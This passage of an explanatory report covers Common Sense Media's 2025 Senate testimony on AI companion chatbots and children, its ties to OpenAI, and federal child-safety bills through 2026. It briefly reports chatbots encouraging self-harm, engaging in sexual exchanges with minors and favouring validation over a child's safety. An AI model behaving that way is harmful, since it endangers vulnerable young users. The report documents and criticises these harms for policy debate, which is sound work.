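2. Congress should make companies liable when their AI systems harm children.
3. Companies should have to test their products for safety and report failures openly.
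4. Congress should not interfere with states' right to make their own AI policies to protect children.

The fourth raised the dispute over preemption at the hearing. Klobuchar asked whether any witness supported blocking state laws, which she thought would leave "basically nothing" in place. Garcia and Raine said no, and nobody spoke in favor.

The first request was the most far-reaching, because it applied to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. ChatGPT could still have helped a 16-year-old with algebra, but it would have had to stop offering comfort after a breakup. Torney said companies defended such conversations by arguing that a refusal could do harm, an argument he called "false and cynical". The argument deserved a better answer than that. In the 2025 survey, 12% of companion users said they used AI companions partly because they could say things they wouldn't tell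 friends or family. For such a teenager, a bare refusal might end their only conversation about the problem, whereas a refusal that led to a counselor could be an improvement.

When Britt asked each witness at the hearing for the one change that would matter most, Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors."

Five weeks later, he proposed a narrower rule in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney* (2025), his October 21 replies to senators' written questions. Companies would not offer a child a companion chatbot capable of any of seven kinds of harm. These include encouraging self-harm, violence or drug use, engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, encouraging secrecy, and putting validation of the child ahead of the child's safety. AB 1064, which Newsom had vetoed eight days earlier, took the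 same approach.

Under this rule, a company that built a safe enough companion could offer it to a 15-year-old, which "no AI companions for minors" would forbid. In the short run the two positions might have the same result, because a chatbot is "capable" of a harm if it can do it at all. One bad answer in a test might be enough to exclude it, and Torney had testified that all the major platforms failed on mental health. His proposal also lacked AB 1064's condition that the harm be foreseeable. Robb and Mann had likewise tied their advice against companions for minors to the current state of the products. The positions can be reconciled as a ban until the products improve, but Torney never told the senators at the hearing what would end the ban.

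### Testers, auditors and lawsuits

The written answers also dealt with the lack of data on how often chatbots fail. Torney wanted companies to publish reports of harmful incidents and figures, broken down by age group, on how often their filters miss harmful material. Companies could work out from their own records how often a teenager's mention of suicide gets a poor response, while outside testers have to make up the teenage users they test with.

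Common Sense Media's risk assessments are themselves legally risky. Torney acknowledged that they "technically violate" the terms of service of virtually every major platform the group tests. OpenAI's policies, for example, prohibited unsolicited safety testing, and Character.AI's rules against misrepresentation could cover an adult posing as a teenager. He asked Congress for a safe harbor law to protect good-faith researchers from being sued or losing their accounts for this kind of work. He also wanted independent auditors to examine AI features meant for young people before companies release them.

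Torney supported private lawsuits by families and an end to forced arbitration in cases involving minors. Arbitration moves a dispute from court to a private proceeding, usually because the user accepted a contract that requires it. Doe had explained that Character.AI argued her son was bound by terms he had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited the company's liability to $100. Torney added that private proceedings keep other parents from learning about a pattern of harm. He also objected to companies treating chat logs as proprietary. Garcia testified that Character.AI had withheld her son's last messages from her as trade secrets.

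### The group's ties to AI companies

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked Torney to compare how open AI developers were to independent evaluation. Torney, who was rating cooperation rather than safety, put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the highly cooperative companies, and Meta and Character.AI among the least cooperative. He had explained Meta's low rating by saying that only its crisis communications team replied when his group sent the company its findings two business days before publication.

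But Common Sense Media was also a partner of OpenAI. On January 29, 2024, Common Sense Media (2024) announced that the two would work together on AI guidelines, educational materials, and a selection of family-friendly chatbots for OpenAI's online store. According to Common Sense Media, the first result was a free course on ChatGPT for schoolteachers. Torney did not mention the partnership in his testimony or written answers, but he recommended that AI companies pay for safety education and work with "organizations like Common Sense Media" to produce it. Coons and the other senators should have known about the partnership when they read his ratings.

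He criticized OpenAI despite the partnership. His testimony included the ChatGPT conversation about the gods, and he faulted the company for having no system to alert Adam Raine's family. But he called the safeguards it had announced "an important first step".

Common Sense Media and OpenAI grew closer in January 2026, when they merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense Media (2026) described the joint version as the strongest measure of its kind in the country. It would have required age assurance, parental controls and independent safety audits, and would have barred chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors. Steyer defended the joint measure by saying that his group had written it and that competing proposals would only confuse voters, and he added, "We welcome OpenAI's full support."

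The announced terms were weaker than what Torney had asked of Congress. They placed "strict limitations" on minors' use of companions rather than banning it. They also left enforcement to California's attorney general and did not mention the private lawsuits Torney had called for in October. Common Sense Media did not say whether OpenAI had objected to a ban or to private lawsuits.

In May 2026, Common Sense Media opened a Youth AI Safety Institute to test products and set standards, with Torney in charge of evaluations. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists, and its annual budget is $20 million, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. Common Sense Media also hired Geoffrey Fowler, the former Washington Post columnist whose article Torney had cited to the Senate as independent corroboration of the Meta tests. Fowler's move came more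 than eight months after the article, and there is no evidence that it affected the reporting.

In response to doubts about the independence of its Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media acknowledges on its website that some funders make products it tests, but says the institute alone controls its standards and published results. The institute also bars funders' current employees from its advisory board. Common Sense Media's past ratings give some support to the claim of independence. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists a "high risk" rating for ChatGPT-5, the same as for a Gemini product for schools, though Google is not among the named funders. Anthropic's Claude was rated "moderate risk", which may simply reflect a safer product. Outsiders will be better able to check such ratings if the institute publishes open-source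 versions of its tests as planned.

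## Its positions on federal chatbot and online safety bills

By early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills that would enact parts of what Torney had asked for at the September 2025 hearing, but it had passed none of them into law. Common Sense Media has stated its positions most clearly on the online safety bills, which mainly concern social media. It has said less publicly about the chatbot bills, although some of them are closer to what it has asked for.

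### The GUARD Act

Senator Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after chairing the hearing. It would bar companies from offering minors AI companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions", as his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) describes them. A company could face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexually explicit conduct with a minor or solicited a minor to commit self-harm or violence. Chatbots would also have to tell users of all ages that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

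Companies would have to verify ages to keep minors out. The US attorney general and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill would set a minimum standard, and states could apply their own laws if these were "at least as protective" of chatbot users.

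The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to approve the bill on April 30, 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day. The Senate bill has since been waiting for a floor vote. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us's *GUARD Act* tracking page is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar after the committee reported it in May.

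No public statement by Common Sense Media for or against the GUARD Act could be found. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, endorsed the bill as part of a coalition of more than 60 organizations, but its announcement does not name the members. K-12 Dive, an education news site, cited Common Sense Media's 2025 survey in its report on the committee vote, but this does not show that Common Sense Media supported the bill.

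At the hearing, Torney called for age assurance and a ban on companions for minors. The GUARD Act contains both, which would explain support for the bill. But in October, a week before Hawley introduced it, Torney had narrowed his proposed ban to companions capable of certain harms, whereas the GUARD Act has no exception for a companion that proves safe.

The bill's effect on ordinary chatbots would depend on how regulators and courts read its definition. ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion, but it can comfort a teenager after a breakup, which looks much like an emotional interaction. Hawley told the committee that the bill would not ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer age-appropriate ones for learning and leisure.

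### Parental accounts, audits and lawsuits

Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium, wrote the CHATBOT Act with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The bill would let minors use chatbots under their parents' control. Companies would have to offer "family accounts" through which parents could oversee their children's use and give consent for teenagers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The most protective settings would be the default. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide.

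Cruz said companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and notify the parent if the minor was connected to a family account (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Torney had faulted OpenAI for having no system to alert Adam Raine's family. The notification requirement responds to that gap, but it would help only families that had connected their accounts.

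The committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026, and it now awaits a vote by the full Senate. The committee's announcement does not specify who would enforce the bill or how it would affect state laws. It lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI among the bill's supporters, but not Common Sense Media, though that omission is only weak evidence of the group's position. In March, Common Sense Media complained that a House package put too much of the burden on parents. The same complaint could apply here, since parents would have to set up the accounts, adjust the settings and monitor what their children were doing.

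The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would put more responsibility on companies, which would have to assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to children, estimate users' ages and undergo an annual independent child safety audit with a public summary. The bill would also bar chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or make them unhealthily dependent, according to the announcement from Curtis's office, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*. Like AB 1064, it would restrict what a chatbot may do to a child but allow safer versions. The announcement names no supporting organizations, so it does not indicate Common Sense Media's view.

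Foushee and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the People-First Chatbot Act in the House on July 9, 2026. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) lists Common Sense Media among the bill's endorsers, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and Fairplay. The bill would set safety and privacy rules for chatbots and let people sue over harmful outcomes. It grew out of a model bill that Consumer Federation of America developed with Fairplay and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, mainly for state legislatures. By July, lawmakers in seven states had introduced the model bill.

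The announced terms of Common Sense Media's California ballot measure with OpenAI did not mention private lawsuits. Six months later, the group endorsed a federal bill that included a right to sue, so it evidently still supported such lawsuits.

### The Kids Online Safety Act and its duty of care

Common Sense Media has a longer record on KOSA. The Senate version would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users under 17. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) lists risks related to suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying, substance abuse and addictive design.

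The duty applies to the design of a product. Suppose a video app keeps recommending extreme diets to a 14-year-old with an eating disorder. Even if each video is legal, a regulator could ask under the Senate's KOSA whether the company took reasonable care to prevent this kind of harm when it designed its recommendation system.

KOSA is of limited use against the chatbots Torney tested. Liu says it covers services minors commonly use, such as social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming. A chatbot inside Instagram might fall under it, but it is less clear that a stand-alone service such as ChatGPT would.

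The Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3 in July 2024, along with COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 law on children's online privacy. In Common Sense Media's *Legislation to Protect Kids’ Safety and Privacy on Social Media* (2024), Steyer thanked senators for a "crucial and significant step". The House did not pass the legislation. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, reintroduced KOSA on May 14, 2025. Steyer praised the states for acting against addictive feeds, then said, "we shouldn't have to do this on a state-by-state basis" (Common Sense Media (2025)).

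He had issued his first statement against the moratorium two days earlier. The two statements are consistent if the federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, though a supporter of preemption could have cited the new one against him. Weiss, the group's chief advocacy officer, later praised the 2024 legislation for protecting states' right to pass and enforce their own laws.

KOSA cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote on August 5, 2026. Blackburn told the committee that the bill had 75 cosponsors, so Senate support is not the main obstacle. The House had already passed a rival version without the duty of care.

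### The KIDS Act

That rival version began with drafts of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 that House members released just before Thanksgiving in 2025. Steyer called them a "non-starter" in Common Sense Media's *Statement on the House Version of the Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). He said they were much weaker than the Senate's bills. He also said their wording could "erase protections currently in law" in both Republican and Democratic states, the same objection he had made to the AI moratorium.

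In March 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, included a revised KOSA in a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. In a March 4 response, Weiss acknowledged that the committee had improved its KOSA since the previous year, but said the group was disappointed with both the package and the accompanying privacy bill. He wanted Congress to place "greater onus on the tech companies", reduce the burden on parents and win more support from both parties. He still considered the Senate's 2024 legislation "a superior product" (Common Sense Media (2026)).

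The committee approved the package along party lines. In May, 45 state attorneys general from both parties warned that it could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

On June 22, Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a compromise. The March text would have displaced state laws covering similar ground, as Bernard (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The June text spared any state law that protected children more. For example, it would require chatbots to suggest a break to minors after three hours. A state that required the reminder after one hour could have lost its rule under the March text but could keep it under the June text. The same applies to California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in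 *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it requires companion chatbot operators to undergo outside child safety audits, which the KIDS Act does not require.

Frank Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling". He said the clause would let states adopt their own duty of care and let existing lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies continue (Pallone's office, *Pallone Celebrates House Passage of Bipartisan KIDS Act to Protect Kids Online*, 2026).

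The compromise did not add a federal duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs and gambling, and financial scams. Eating disorders are not on the list, so the video app in the earlier example could comply with this requirement without changing what it recommends to the 14-year-old. A separate rule might help the 14-year-old more, because it would require the app to turn off personalized recommendations for minors by default.

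The chatbot rules are also modest. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it isn't a person, avoid claiming to be a licensed professional, and provide details of suicide and crisis hotlines. Its maker would need policies on violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, but not on self-harm. ChatGPT had referred Adam Raine to a hotline several times, so the hotline rule would have added little in his case. The package commissions a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health but does not ban AI companions.

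The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the act. State attorneys general could also sue, except while the commission had a case pending against the same company.

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29 by 267 to 117. The fast-track procedure it used requires two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes, so the bill had only 11 to spare. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Marsha Blackburn's office, condemned the House for removing the duty of care. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that the bill would help social media companies defend themselves in court against claims that they had harmed children, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Pallone's stated intent partly answers that concern, but a company could still tell a judge that Congress had left the duty out.

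No statement by Common Sense Media on the final House text could be found. The compromise resolved the group's objection about state laws and won over leading Democrats. It also dropped a requirement for verifiable parental consent to certain safeguards and tools, which may have eased the burden on parents. But it did not adopt the duty of care in the Senate legislation that the group preferred. Fairplay (2026), Common Sense Media's partner against the moratorium, called the House vote "a valuable step forward" but insufficient. Common Sense Media may have agreed, though it could also have opposed the bill outright.

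The Senate has not passed the KIDS Act. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, all of these bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The bills and the four requests

Judged by published summaries of their provisions on chatbots, the GUARD, CHATBOT and KIDS Acts compare with Torney's four requests to Congress as follows.

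| Bill | Age assurance and limits on companions | Liability for harm to children | Safety testing and open reporting | Respect for state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Yes | Partly, through government penalties | No | Yes, if at least as protective |
| CHATBOT Act | Partly, through parental consent and controls | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| KIDS Act, as passed by the House | No | Partly, through government lawsuits | No; its audits cover social media | Yes, if more protective |

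The GUARD Act most closely matches Common Sense Media's positions, but neither it nor the KIDS Act would require chatbot companies to test their products and publish the results. The SAFE KIDS Act would come much closer to requiring this, and the People-First Chatbot Act would allow the private lawsuits that Torney supported in his written answers. These two bills have made less progress in Congress than the GUARD and KIDS Acts.

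### Objections to age checks and companion bans

To exclude minors, a company has to find out which of its users are adults. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* that the more accurate methods, such as checking identity documents, threaten everyone's privacy and free speech. It adds that young people can easily get around many of the checks. If so, adults would hand over their documents, and some of the teenagers the law was meant to protect would still use AI companions.

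The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar argument about the KIDS Act, which requires age verification only for pornography sites. The act's online safety rules apply when a platform knows or should have known that a user is a minor. Joe Mullin of the EFF said that, to avoid liability, companies would collect more information about age, including passports, facial scans and records of users' activity. Bernard notes that the act also states that it does not require companies to collect new information about age. That provision gives companies a defense in court, but a cautious company might prefer to check ages. LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills* that the EFF has the same concern about the Senate's duty of care and that NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposes KOSA.

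Other critics object to government control over speech. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) accepts that officials can pursue people who use a service to cause harm. But she told Roll Call that the First Amendment doesn't let the government "redesign the architecture of the places we ...". David Inserra of the Cato Institute argued that KOSA would let the government label lawful content as dangerous to minors and then push platforms to suppress it.

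Common Sense Media answered the speech objection when it supported AB 1709, a California bill on social media accounts for children under 16. Steyer said in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026) that the bill "goes after the design, not the speech." This is a good defense of limits on autoplay, since a child can still look up and watch any video. It works less well for a ban on AI companions, because the product is the conversation itself, which the ban would keep minors from having. Supporters of a ban would need to argue that the danger to children justifies the restriction, and evidence such as Torney's would matter more than the distinction between design and speech.

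To protect privacy, a company could meet Torney's request by estimating users' ages and asking for documents only when the estimate was uncertain. The SAFE KIDS Act takes a similar approach by requiring age estimation and strict protection of the data. Estimating ages first would be more proportionate than demanding a passport from every adult who wants to use a chatbot, but it would not satisfy the EFF, which also objects to facial scans and to companies studying users' activity to guess their age.

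ITIF also objects that the GUARD Act gives parents no say. Under a complete ban, a mother who thought a companion chatbot was helping her shy 16-year-old practice conversation could not let the teenager use it, and the law would treat that teenager the same as a 13-year-old. ITIF would rather give parents better controls and more information about what companions discuss with children. These measures would help parents who are already involved, but they would do little for a child whose parents don't know about the chatbot.
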